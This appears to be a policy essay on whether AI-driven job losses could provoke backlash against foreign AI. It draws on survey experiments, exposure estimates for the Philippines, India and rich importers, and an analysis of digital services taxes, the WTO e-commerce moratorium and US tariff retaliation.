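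Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, offers a better account of whom people blame. A decade of national surveys shows that Americans like technology even though they worry that it will replace workers. In Wu's survey experiment, people who read about this threat were generally reluctant to restrict technology. They looked for other ways to help American workers and favoured policies against outsiders, though Republicans and Democrats chose different groups to penalize. People may know that a machine took the job and still prefer a remedy that restricts foreigners.

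Better information could correct people's mistakes about what causes job losses, but it would do little to change which remedy they prefer. If Wu is right, foreigners could face a backlash over AI they did not build. For example, an American call-centre worker who loses her job to American software might support a tax on outsourcing to Manila.

In a country that imports its AI, a politician could blame lost jobs on both the technology and the foreign company that supplies it. But Germans who use ChatGPT every day may like it as much as Americans do, which would make that message less effective.

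### Generative AI

Most of these experiments describe factories and robots. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, directly compares offshoring with generative AI, which produces text or images. The 6,000 respondents, from the United States and Canada, took part in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of the options people choose between to measure how much each feature affects their choices. The features included effects on jobs and prices, since both AI and offshoring can eliminate jobs and make things cheaper.

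*Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*, a summary of research by Magistro and colleagues, reports that respondents favoured AI over offshoring and that a divide is emerging between the American parties. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes work by the same team, who found that opinions about AI tend to follow existing political divisions and that politicians could exploit them. AI bought from abroad has something in common with both AI and offshoring, so the comparison between them does not show which one voters would see it as resembling.

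The preference for technology over offshoring extends beyond North America. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, showed people in ten countries an extract from a candidate's speech. Depending on the version, the candidate promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. Some versions also included populist language, and others included both populist language and hostility to ethnic outsiders.

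People were less supportive of protecting workers from technology than from the other two threats. But every version of the message appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, with or without populist or ethno-nationalist language. Politicians could therefore win these workers over with a nationalist message about AI, but a plain promise of protection would work too.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, 45% said they would sign a petition about it, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 24% knew that language models work by prediction.

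The other respondents read a statement by a fictional politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. That statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements also brought people's views closer together, because the optimistic one had more effect on pessimists and the pessimistic one on optimists.

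The statements did not make people more willing to act, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign a petition by about three points. Across all groups, almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did when given a link to the real petitions on Change.org. Just over half of those signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had mostly avoided the subject, since an issue that neither divides nor mobilizes voters is of little use in a campaign.

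That may have changed since late 2024, as AI has become more capable and more people have used it. The statements also focused on how the technology affects work rather than who sells it. A speech blaming an American or Chinese company might mobilize people who ignored one about automation in general.

Voting data also suggest that technology makes people less likely to vote. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties with more exposure to industrial robots. Exposure to Chinese imports did not reduce turnout, although both lowered incomes by similar amounts. Their survey experiment suggests that people hold different beliefs about what can be done about each. People may vote against imports because a government can impose tariffs, but stay home when they think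 nobody can stop automation. If so, foreign AI could lead more people to vote than domestic AI would, because a government can tax or ban a foreign service.

Personal experience may shape workers' views more than speeches do. Battiston and colleagues describe a study in which Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxes on automation and regulation of AI but not for ordinary redistribution. A translator who watches a model translate well may care little which country it comes from.

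All the stories about layoffs also exaggerate how suddenly AI takes jobs. So far employers have mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners, and these experiments did not measure whom graduates blame when they never receive an offer.

### Countries that buy their AI

Most participants in these studies live in the United States, the leading AI exporter, so their answers are the least useful evidence of how people react to foreign AI. Chaudoin and Mangini predict that in a country with no high-tech industry to protect, workers who lose their jobs to automation would want regulation more than Americans do and compensation less. This prediction fits AI importers well, but they did not test it abroad.

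Some evidence from importing countries is relevant to parts of the argument. Megumi Naoi, whom Chaudoin and Mangini cite, surveyed people in the United States and Japan and found that reminders of job losses from trade raised support for protection and lowered support for compensating the losers in both countries. Battiston and colleagues found that attitudes to AI were similar across Germany, Italy and the United States, despite their different welfare states and labour laws. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues used an experiment in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to test how information about costs and benefits affects views of automation. None of these studies compared foreign technology with domestic technology outside the United States.

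Only one experiment here varies the nationality of AI itself, and it is a small pilot. Zhang and Zu (*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, 2025 conference poster) asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage a technology, either AI or electric vehicles. They varied how advanced it was and whether it came from the United States, a friendly country or a competitor. Support for encouraging its use averaged 3.5 for American technology, compared with 2.9 for advanced technology from a friendly country and 2.6 for advanced technology from a competitor.

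These averages suggest that people prefer domestic technology and that coming from a friendly country helps foreign technology only a little. But if respondents were split evenly among the six combinations of origin and sophistication, each group had about 33 people, and a gap of 0.3 between two groups could easily be due to chance. The direction of the gap is also unclear, because the poster's table of averages puts friendly countries 0.3 above competitors, while its regression shows an effect of −0.30 for friendly countries. One of the two may have its labels reversed. Zhang and Zu plan a full study with 2,200 people each in the United States and China, the two main AI exporters.

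A more useful experiment would ask office workers in Germany, Japan or Canada about layoffs caused by domestic, American and Chinese AI. It would let them choose between financial help, limits on all AI and limits on foreign AI alone. If American AI drew more anger than domestic AI, the argument that layoffs could fuel a backlash against the United States would be much stronger. If workers reacted the same way to both, governments would probably face demands for rules and benefits that apply regardless of where the technology comes from.

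The effect of losing export work needs a separate test, because in these experiments foreigners take jobs from the respondents' own country. None tested whom people would blame if a foreign client replaced them with AI. The Filipino unions' campaign against employers and a domestic labour rule suggests that losing work because of a decision made abroad does not automatically turn people against foreigners.

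## Would AI services hit other countries as Chinese goods hit the United States?

In rich countries that buy foreign AI, job losses would probably spread across more places than they did in the China shock and fall on people better able to find new work. The Philippines and India are more vulnerable because most of their service exports come from a few cities and foreign clients can leave quickly.

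### How many workers are exposed

The most detailed comparison of the two shocks, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*, covers only American workers. The American think tank measured how much Chinese imports rose between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output. About 82% of workers were in industries where the share didn't rise, and another 14% were in industries where it rose by less than 15 percentage points. The remaining 5%, about six million people, worked in industries where it rose by 15 points or more, such as toys and sporting goods (70 points) and footwear (77). These six million people were about a third of all manufacturing workers.

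For AI, the researchers looked at occupations, using earlier research in which human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes. Nobody knows how many of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job disappears, so they tried several cutoffs. Less than 1% of workers are in occupations where AI could do 90% of the tasks, but 27% are in occupations where it could do half.

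The result depends heavily on the choice of cutoff. Estimates of American jobs lost to Chinese competition range from one to two million, equal to between a sixth and a third of the number of heavily exposed workers. If AI eliminated jobs at the same rate, less than a third of 1% of all jobs would be lost under the narrowest cutoff, and between 4.5% and 9% under the broadest. The estimate from the narrowest cutoff is probably too low now, because AI agents can finish much longer tasks than they could at the time of those early GPT-4 ratings.

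Other rich countries are about as exposed to AI as the United States. For each of 141 countries, *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) averaged the exposure of occupations, weighted by how many people work in each occupation. Scores ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a very large financial industry. The share of office and knowledge workers in employment explains most of the differences. That share is 61% in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

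The number of workers understates what a country that exports services could lose. Office and knowledge workers earn about 30% of all wages in India, roughly twice their share of jobs. The IT industry employs 5.8 million people, about 1% of Indian workers, but it sold $224.4 billion of software abroad in 2024–25, according to IANS's *STPI’s expansion spurs IT growth in India's non-metro cities*. India's total services exports equalled 10% of its GDP in the first half of 2025–26, according to the country's Press Information Bureau.

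*Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an IMF working paper, estimates that 14% of workers in the Philippines have jobs that AI could replace rather than assist. Business process outsourcing has the highest proportion of such jobs. It employs only about 3% of workers but accounts for most of the country's services exports.

### How quickly the losses could come

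American imports from China grew about thirteenfold between 1991 and 2007, while Anthropic's revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. But Anthropic's revenue started from almost nothing, so its growth is a poor guide to job losses. So far, employers have mostly responded to AI by hiring less.

The Economic Innovation Group accepts that the speed of AI adoption could undermine its comparison, since replacing someone who works on a laptop might be as simple as installing an AI agent. It considers a sudden collapse unlikely because data centres take time to build and have met political opposition. Prices of computing equipment are also rising at their fastest rate since 1959.

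These limits may protect an individual call centre less than a country's whole workforce. A call centre with one large client loses nearly all its income when the contract ends, while a furniture factory with many customers could lose them over several years.

Tourism is a recent example of a service export that shrank abruptly. Chinese travel to Japan halved after Beijing issued a travel advisory in November 2025. *Trade Tensions Meet the Gig Economy* (2026) examined records from Japan's largest platform for single-shift jobs. Advertised pay immediately fell in the prefectures that had depended more on Chinese visitors, relative to other prefectures, and it stayed lower. The fall was larger for shifts starting at the hours when hotels and shops hire. There was no robust change in the number of jobs advertised or in total employment.

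When fewer Canadians visited the United States, by contrast, employment fell but hourly wages did not change significantly, according to Kurmann and colleagues, whom the Japanese study cites. The difference may depend on how often employers set pay. Employers on the Japanese platform set it for every shift, and clients of online freelancers set it for every task, so a loss of foreign customers reaches workers through lower pay. Call-centre agents on regular salaries seem more likely to lose their jobs or never get hired.

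### Cities that depend on foreign clients

The China shock was so damaging partly because it hit a few places very hard. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the ten American commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. For AI, the ten most exposed zones have only 1.2 times the average. David Autor makes the same point about office work in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, an interview with Gardels. He says the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but "there is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear."

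The ratios make the contrast look a little larger than it is. If 27% of workers in an average zone are exposed to AI, no zone can have more than 3.7 times that share, which would be its entire workforce. The broad cutoff also counts many workers in the average zone as exposed. If 5% of workers in an average zone were heavily exposed to Chinese imports, the ten worst-hit zones would have had about 29%, close to the 27% exposed to AI in an average zone today.

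A central bank can offset a nationwide shock more easily than one that hits a single town, because its interest rate cuts apply to the whole country. This argument fits the United States better than Germany, which cannot cut rates on its own because the European Central Bank sets them for the euro area.

The Philippines and India have cities that resemble a clerical capital. At the end of 2021, about 71% of the Philippines' 1.44 million IT-BPM workers were in Metro Manila, according to figures in Manila Bulletin's *Provinces now account for 30% of BPO jobs* (2022). About one Filipino in eight lives there, so the region had nearly six times the national average of these jobs per resident. Exposure to Chinese imports was about as concentrated in the ten worst-hit American zones, although the two measures differ.

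India's software exports are even more concentrated. The state of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, produced 4.09 trillion of the 9.43 trillion rupees (43%) of IT exports in a 2023–24 table in *Software Technology Park* (2025), from India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry. Karnataka's IT minister expected 5.5 trillion rupees for 2025–26, all but about 0.09 trillion of it from Bengaluru, according to Bizz Buzz's *Karnataka targets Rs 5.50L-cr IT exports* (2026). Bengaluru has about 1% of India's people and sells more than 40% of the exports in the ministry's table. The table covers only companies registered with a government software scheme and omits special economic zones, which exported another 7.2 trillion rupees of software in 2022–23, according to the data-journalism site Factly. Karnataka was among the leaders there too.

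Metro Manila and Bengaluru depend less on foreign clients than the worst-hit American towns depended on factories. Metro Manila's million IT-BPM workers are about 11% of its working-age population of perhaps nine million. Bengaluru has more than one million technology workers, according to the property firm CBRE, or about 10% of its working-age population. In 2000, manufacturing employed 43% of working-age people in North Hickory and 17% in Raleigh-Cary. Both Asian cities are also large and varied, which should help them recover as Raleigh did.

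Metro Manila's dependence on IT-BPM work looks greater if informal work is left out. A business survey by the Philippine Statistics Authority counted about 5.4 million workers, a small fraction of the national total, and 42.6% of them were in the capital region. Metro Manila's IT-BPM workforce equals more than 40% of the survey's count for the region. The two counts come from different sources and perhaps different years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the capital's better jobs depend on foreign clients.

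Other local businesses depend on them too. IT-BPM companies accounted for 44% of the office space let or sold in the Philippines in 2024, according to figures from the property firm Colliers in Malaya Business Insight (2025). Karnataka's expected IT exports for 2025–26 equal about a sixth of the state's economy, assuming a population of 68 million and the output per person given in PRS Legislative Research's *Karnataka Budget Analysis 2026-27*.

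The industry is also spreading out. Philippine IT-BPM jobs outside Metro Manila grew from about 270,000 in 2016 to 420,000 in 2021, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India's Tech Geography in Transition* describes a similar shift away from India's older centres. This makes the capital less important to the industry but could make other places more vulnerable. A provincial city with two large call centres and few other big employers would resemble North Hickory more than Manila does.

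### Whether educated workers could find other good jobs

Most Americans heavily exposed to Chinese imports had no more than a high-school education, and only 6% had an advanced degree. Among workers in occupations that meet the broadest cutoff for AI exposure, most have at least a bachelor's degree and 18% have an advanced one. They also earn more, with 43% in the top third of American earners, compared with about a third of the workers exposed to Chinese imports. Under the narrowest cutoff, the share is nearly two-thirds.

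Higher-paid workers have usually recovered better from job losses. Over 16 years, low-paid workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese competition lost 1.2 years of their initial earnings relative to similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing. The Economic Innovation Group cites similar patterns after the 2008 recession and the decline of coal mining. It concludes that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that coped well with the China shock, so the damage should be milder.

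This may be too optimistic. When an engineer left a failing furniture company in 2003, employers elsewhere still needed engineers. AI can do part of the work in many professions at once, so the next job may be just as exposed to AI. Online freelancers, for example, have tended to move from one exposed skill to another.

The Economic Innovation Group also considers what would happen if most of the 27% lost their jobs. It thinks rapid economic growth and government support would soften the damage, though it admits that past shocks would then be a poor guide. A country that lost jobs because its exports fell could not count on that growth, since most of the savings from cheaper customer service go to clients abroad.

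Exposed workers in the Philippines are also better educated and better paid than average, and they tend to be young, urban and female. Cucio and Hennig think AI would do more to help workers than to replace them in 61% of highly exposed jobs, but most BPO jobs are not among these. Higher-skilled work in the same industry could absorb only a few BPO workers. IBPAP's *Industry Overview* (2026) reports 1.68 million people in contact centres and business process services, 190,000 in IT and digital services, and fewer than 16,000 in animation and game development. If a tenth of the contact centre and business process workers needed new jobs in IT and digital services, that workforce would have to nearly double.

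Software engineers in Bengaluru would have more to lose. Their average pay is $40,967 a year, according to Deccan Herald's *B'luru amongst top 12 tech powerhouses globally*. That is seven or eight times Karnataka's average income per person, so many would take a large pay cut if they left the industry. But their pay is low by international standards, which may protect them. An engineer in San Francisco costs $184,593 a year, so an employer who can replace only one of the two with AI saves about four and a half times as much by replacing the American.

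Women are more exposed to AI than men in 91% of the countries that Murugan and colleagues could compare. In the Philippines the exposure scores are 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men, mainly because more women do clerical, sales and professional work. The evidence on how voters reacted to Chinese imports comes mostly from factory towns, so it is a weak guide to how young, college-educated women in Manila would vote.

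### Why employers would defend foreign AI

In the China shock, American manufacturers faced competition they could not match on price. Autor told Gardels that many businesses will instead welcome AI because they can do the same work "with fewer inputs." Some American companies had also gained from cheap Chinese parts, but a furniture maker and its workers could both ask for a tariff on sofas. A German insurer that replaces its claims handlers with an American model would oppose those workers in any argument about restricting the model.

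Owners and workers in Manila have more in common, because a BPO firm whose client switches to AI loses business to a cheaper competitor, just as the furniture maker did. But foreigners own most Philippine contact centres, according to the World Bank report described by the Manila Bulletin. Large international BPO firms can sell AI to the same clients and keep some of the income even if the agents lose their jobs. Foreign ownership could also give angry workers someone abroad to blame.

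The public may resist restrictions as well. Millions of Americans had Chinese sofas and shoes in their homes, but they could switch to another brand without learning anything new. People who use a chatbot every day for homework or job applications would notice at once if the government blocked it or made it more expensive. The average Filipino internet user visited ChatGPT 1.67 times in March 2024, nearly four times the world average.

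Murugan and colleagues found that the countries with the most exposed jobs also use AI the most. A 0.10 increase in a country's exposure score was associated with a 19-percentage-point increase in the share of working-age people using generative AI. Governments under the most pressure to protect jobs may therefore also anger the most users if they restrict AI. But people who use AI heavily don't necessarily like it. Murugan and colleagues cite surveys in which people in rich countries trusted AI less than people in developing countries did, and an Anthropic study in which Claude users in more exposed occupations were more likely to worry about losing their jobs.

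### No port or closed factory to photograph

Job losses from AI services may be harder to see, and to trace to another country, than those from Chinese goods. Factory closures gave politicians a specific place and date to point to, and container ships made it clear that the competition came from China. AI services arrive over the internet, and when a company stops hiring, there is no comparable event for the news to show.

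Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, partly because an announcement can attract regulators' attention, according to Nearshore Americas. Late in 2025 Wipro, an Indian IT company, put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status, allegedly for poor performance. If AI were the real reason in cases like this, the public could not easily tell. Losses through lower pay, as in Japan, are even harder to see.

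Visible losses could still come later. If large BPO firms left Manila, they would leave behind empty office towers, closed food stalls and thousands of laid-off workers who know one another. That would look more like a factory closure than anything likely to happen in Cologne, where a few insurers and banks might each leave some jobs unfilled.

### Autor and Slok on the analogy

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, thinks the comparison with China is reassuring. In Apollo's *Is AI the New China Shock* (2026), he argues that AI will cause immediate job losses in exposed industries, as Chinese imports did, but that growth elsewhere will keep national unemployment low. He notes that half of American job growth since 1980 came from occupations that did not exist then, and predicts that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates.

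Autor said on a podcast that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock" (quoted in Rogelberg 2026, *'The gains will be substantial'*). He thinks AI will change tasks within many industries, whereas Chinese competition wiped out whole industries at once. He still expects AI to displace workers and cause a good deal of disruption.

Even if Slok is right about total employment, a backlash could follow. American unemployment was low for much of the China shock, yet voters in places that lost factories still changed how they voted. Many of the new jobs there went to people other than the laid-off factory workers. Slok's argument is also more reassuring for the United States than for other countries, because the largest AI companies pay their staff and most of their taxes there.

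The differences Autor describes mostly hold for rich countries that buy AI, but they are weaker for countries that export services. Clerical work is more concentrated in Manila than in any American city, and many of the city's outsourcing firms would face a cheaper foreign competitor. Contact centres and related services employ nearly nine in ten outsourcing workers, so AI that answered most calls could come close to eliminating the industry.

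### When a country loses its speciality

*After Equilibrium* (2025), George Yean's memo on trade politics, suggests another reason to expect a stronger reaction in service-exporting countries. Yean argues that countries accept losing the industries they are bad at because they expect to sell more of what they do well. If foreign competition then takes the industries they specialise in, they have gained little in return for giving up the old ones. Voters feel cheated, the country's prospects worsen, and national pride suffers.

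Yean's main examples come from the United States, which accepted the loss of most of its textile and consumer-electronics industries but fought Japan over cars and computer chips in the 1980s. It imposed broad tariffs on China only once Chinese companies were competing in many advanced industries. Yean also analysed congressional speeches on trade from 1990 to 2024 and found that after 2010 both parties increasingly talked about deindustrialization and the loss of well-paid jobs.

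The speeches fit the theory, but the rise of the Tea Party and Donald Trump could also explain them. Yean's abstract reports a supportive survey experiment that the memo describes only as a plan. Local voting is also a problem for the theory, because towns that made furniture moved towards nationalists even though furniture was hardly an American speciality. Yean treats the first China shock as a matter of regional politics, so the theory may explain national policy better than local anger.

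If Yean is right, the danger is greatest in countries that built their growth on services. India accounted for only 1.8% of the world's goods exports in 2024, according to India's Press Information Bureau, so it could not easily replace lost software contracts with factory exports. Luxembourg might react strongly if AI took over much of its financial work. Germans, whose country specialises in cars and machinery, might object more to Chinese electric cars than to American software that processes insurance claims.

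But the theory is about opposition to imports, and a country that loses export contracts may have no import to oppose. Yean also expects people to tolerate competition from an ally more readily, as Americans did when Taiwan and South Korea took over much of the world's chip production.

The table shows how each feature would affect the chance of a backlash.

| Feature | Service exporters, such as the Philippines and India | Rich countries that buy AI, such as Germany |
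|---|---|---|
| Size | Raises it: few workers, but a large share of export income | Uncertain: under 1% to 27% of workers, judging by American figures |
| Speed | Raises it: a client can end a large contract at once | Lowers it so far: employers mostly hire fewer people |
| Geography | Raises it: a few cities do most of the work | Lowers it: office jobs are widespread |
| Workers affected | Raises it: few local jobs pay as well | Lowers it, unless AI also takes the alternatives |
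| Visibility | Lowers it, unless office towers empty | Lowers it: no closed factory or port |
| Local employers | Mixed: BPO firms lose clients, but some can sell AI themselves | Lowers it: companies want the AI |
| Consumers | Lowers it: many people use foreign AI | Lowers it: many people use foreign AI |
| National speciality | Raises it: services are what these countries sell abroad | Raises it mainly in financial centres such as Luxembourg |

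## Can governments tax AI services from abroad, and how does Washington respond?

Governments can tax AI services from abroad, but most digital taxes now in force do not cover them. Those taxes fall mainly on advertising and online marketplaces, and the usual rate of 3% is far too low to save jobs. Taxing AI services could still start a trade dispute. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax.

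### Why tariffs miss AI services

Customs officers charge a tariff when goods enter a country, applying a percentage set by the product's code to its declared value. A server full of GPUs goes through this process, but the answers it produces do not. When the German insurer sends a claim file across the Atlantic to an American model and gets an assessment back, nobody files a customs declaration.

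The insurer's 500 handlers used to close 1.5 million claims a year, so a duty on each transmission would require a value for every claim. Officials could work from the monthly invoice instead, but the duty would then effectively be a sales tax. If the American company ran the model in a Frankfurt data centre, only the payment would cross a border, not the answers.

Until this year, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They adopted this moratorium in 1998 and regularly renewed it, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). It covered software downloads, cloud services, games, music and e-books, but not parcels ordered online, according to PwC's *WTO electronic transmissions moratorium expires*. Lawyers disagree about whether it covered the content sent or only the act of sending it,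 according to the World Trade Institute (2026). If it covered only the act of sending, countries were always free to charge duty on an AI model's answer.

The WTO's moratorium on e-commerce tariffs lapsed at the end of March 2026, after ministers meeting in Cameroon ran out of time. They could not agree on how long to extend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). It had lapsed once before, in 1999, and members restored it two years later, the head of the WTO told reporters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*. The WTO's General Council also met in October 2026 without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

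Many countries have kept the ban among themselves. Sixty-six WTO members, with about 70% of world trade, decided to apply a separate agreement on electronic commerce that rules out such duties between them (PwC, 2026). The United States and several other countries made their own temporary pledge on 2 April (Kanth, *WTO*, 2026). In July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned the e-commerce agreement's status within the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the agreement, according to the Trade β Blog (2026).

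Few governments are likely to use their new freedom to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions soon, because doing so would be technically, legally and politically difficult, according to VATupdate's *WTO 14th Ministerial Conference longstanding moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions* (2026). The WTO's rules on services are a separate obstacle, because each member lists the sectors in which it promises to treat foreign suppliers like its own. The EU's list includes computer services. A tax on foreign AI alone would probably break that promise, so a government that wants to tax American AI has good reason to tax domestic companies too.

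### How a digital services tax works

A digital services tax (DST) is a tax on the revenue, not the profit, that large digital companies earn from users in a country. Under the usual international rules, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or other fixed presence there. A search engine can earn a lot from users in Italy without having such a presence.

In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, put a 3% digital services tax into his plan for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*, sets out its terms, which work in three steps:

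1. The tax applies only to companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million and digital revenue in the EU above €50 million.
2. The taxable revenue is what a company earns in the EU from online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data.
3. The company pays 3% of that revenue, whether or not it makes a profit.

Suppose a company has worldwide turnover of €4 billion. In the EU it earns €100 million from advertising, €60 million in marketplace commissions and €200 million from subscriptions to its own software. It passes both thresholds and pays 3% of the €160 million from advertising and commissions, or €4.8 million, but nothing on the subscriptions.

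Because the tax is charged on revenue, it takes a larger share of profit from less profitable companies. A 3% tax takes a tenth of the profit of a company that keeps 30 cents of every euro as profit, but three-fifths if the company keeps only five cents. An AI company that spends most of its revenue on computing power could owe the tax in a year when it makes a loss.

Poland's draft law, published on 31 July 2026, sets out how officials would decide which revenue comes from Poland. According to KPMG's *Poland* (2026), they would locate users by their devices' internet addresses or similar data. A company that shows the same advertising campaign in several countries would pay tax on its revenue in proportion to the share of displays seen in Poland. A marketplace would pay tax on its whole commission if both buyer and seller were in Poland, and on half if only one was.

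Poland would then subtract the company's Polish corporate tax, research spending and investment from the bill. A company with 100 million zlotys of taxable revenue would start with a bill of 3 million. If it had paid 2 million in Polish corporate tax and spent 1 million on equipment for a Warsaw office, it would owe nothing. A company with no office, staff or profits in Poland would pay the full 3 million.

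### Do these taxes reach AI subscriptions?

The Polish and EU taxes probably would not apply to the German insurer's AI bill. Poland's draft covers online interfaces that connect users with one another, but a chatbot user interacts only with the company's model. The draft also exempts interfaces that mainly supply the provider's own digital content, as well as direct sales through a supplier's own website. An AI subscription seems to fit one of these exemptions, though tax officials and courts would decide. The bill also falls outside Costa's EU plan, because the insurer is not buying advertising, using a marketplace or paying for user data.

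AI companies could still owe tax on other income. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, and the same advertisements in Europe would be taxable. Commissions would also be taxable if an AI assistant booked hotels or sold other companies' goods. The tax treatment is less clear for cloud companies that offer other firms' models. Amazon's commission looks like taxable marketplace income if it merely connects a buyer with Anthropic, but the sale looks exempt if Amazon buys the service and resells it.

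Some governments have written broader laws. Turkey's tax covers sales of computer programs and applications, so it could plausibly include chatbot subscriptions. India charged foreign companies 2% on their online sales of goods and services from 2020 until it abolished the levy in 2024. That levy would have applied to AI companies too.

The Polish and EU drafts of 2026 keep the three categories of revenue that the European Commission chose in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The best-known proposal for a tax on AI use came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the US government, which would redistribute it. If Washington taxed American companies' worldwide sales in this way, some of the money from German customers would go to compensate Americans.

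### A 3% tax on the German insurer's AI bill

Suppose Germany had a digital services tax that covered AI. The insurer in the earlier example replaced 500 claims handlers, who cost it $40 million a year, with an American model that costs $3.6 million a year. A 3% tax on that bill would raise $108,000 a year, or $216 for each lost job, which is less than one handler used to cost the insurer per working day.

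The tax would not save the jobs, because Germany would need a rate of more than 1,000% to make the model as expensive as the handlers. The AI company would legally owe the tax, but it could add the $108,000 to the insurer's bill, as advertising and app-store companies have done with existing taxes. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told Stanciuc that European sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying those taxes.

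Germany already taxes the AI bill much more heavily. The insurer owes 19% value-added tax (VAT) on services it buys from abroad, which comes to $684,000. Most companies can reclaim VAT, but insurers cannot, because Germany charges no VAT on their premiums. Handlers' wages carry no VAT, so the tax system already favours them slightly, but the insurer still saves nearly $36 million.

The calculations below assume that the insurer keeps the whole saving as profit and that none of the handlers finds other work. They use a corporate tax rate of about 30% and put taxes and social contributions at 48% of the cost of employing someone, roughly the figure for an average single worker in Germany.

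| Effect on German public budgets | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 3% digital services tax on the AI bill | +108,000 |
| 19% VAT on the AI bill | +684,000 |
| Corporate tax on the insurer's extra profit | about +10.7 million |
| Lost taxes and contributions on wages | about −19.2 million |

A government that wants to compensate the handlers would therefore find about a hundred times as much money in the insurer's profit as in a tax on the AI company. Washington would also have little reason to object to an ordinary tax on a German insurer. If competition forced the insurer to pass its savings on to policyholders, there would be less profit to tax, but the policyholders would have more to spend.

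A digital services tax raises more when it covers a whole market. The European Commission expects Costa's version to raise about €5.9 billion a year, and the Polish government expects nearly 31.7 billion zlotys over ten years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku. Budżet ma zyskać na nim miliardy* (2026). Most of that would come from advertising and marketplaces. A 3% tax by every foreign government on Anthropic's estimated $11 billion of foreign sales in the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $330 million.

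Under Costa's plan, the money would go into the EU's common budget, where it would reduce the pressure on member states to contribute more. It would not necessarily reach people who lose their jobs, because leaders would have to decide separately to spend it on retraining or benefits.

The tax is even weaker for countries that lose export work, because they cannot tax a sale between two American companies. If the Philippine government instead taxed the digital services that Filipinos buy, at a rate of 3% it would need $333 million of taxable sales to replace the $10 million a year lost with 500 call-centre jobs. If AI replaced every Philippine contact centre, taxable sales would have to exceed the country's annual output to make up the loss. Filipino citizens and companies might also end up paying the tax themselves.

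### American retaliation in Paris and Ottawa

France adopted a 3% digital services tax in July 2019. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) immediately opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs or take other measures against foreign practices it judges unfair. In December the USTR concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne, cheese and handbags.

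The tariffs that followed in July 2020 were much smaller, 25% on $1.3 billion of goods such as cosmetics and handbags. The USTR delayed them to leave time for talks and never collected them. By then the USTR was also investigating other countries, some of which were only considering a tax. In October 2021 the United States made a truce with France, Britain, Italy, Spain and Austria, dropping its tariffs and letting them keep their taxes until new global rules on taxing large companies took effect. Those rules have not taken effect, and all five taxes remain.

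Canada gave way much faster. Its 3% tax applied to revenue as far back as 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later the Canadian government said it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed. Turkey has also yielded to American pressure, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026).

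Dependence on the American market probably explains much of the difference between Canada and France. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with less than a tenth of France's. France also had the EU's support, since EU countries share a trade policy and retaliate together. Britain had neither advantage to the same degree. Its finance minister considered changing its 2% tax under American pressure, according to Euronews (2025), but Britain kept the tax.

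### The 100% threat and the law behind it

On 26 June 2026 Trump wrote that any country imposing a digital services tax would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026). He singled out European countries. The tariff would override any trade deal, "whether implemented, signed, or not", according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

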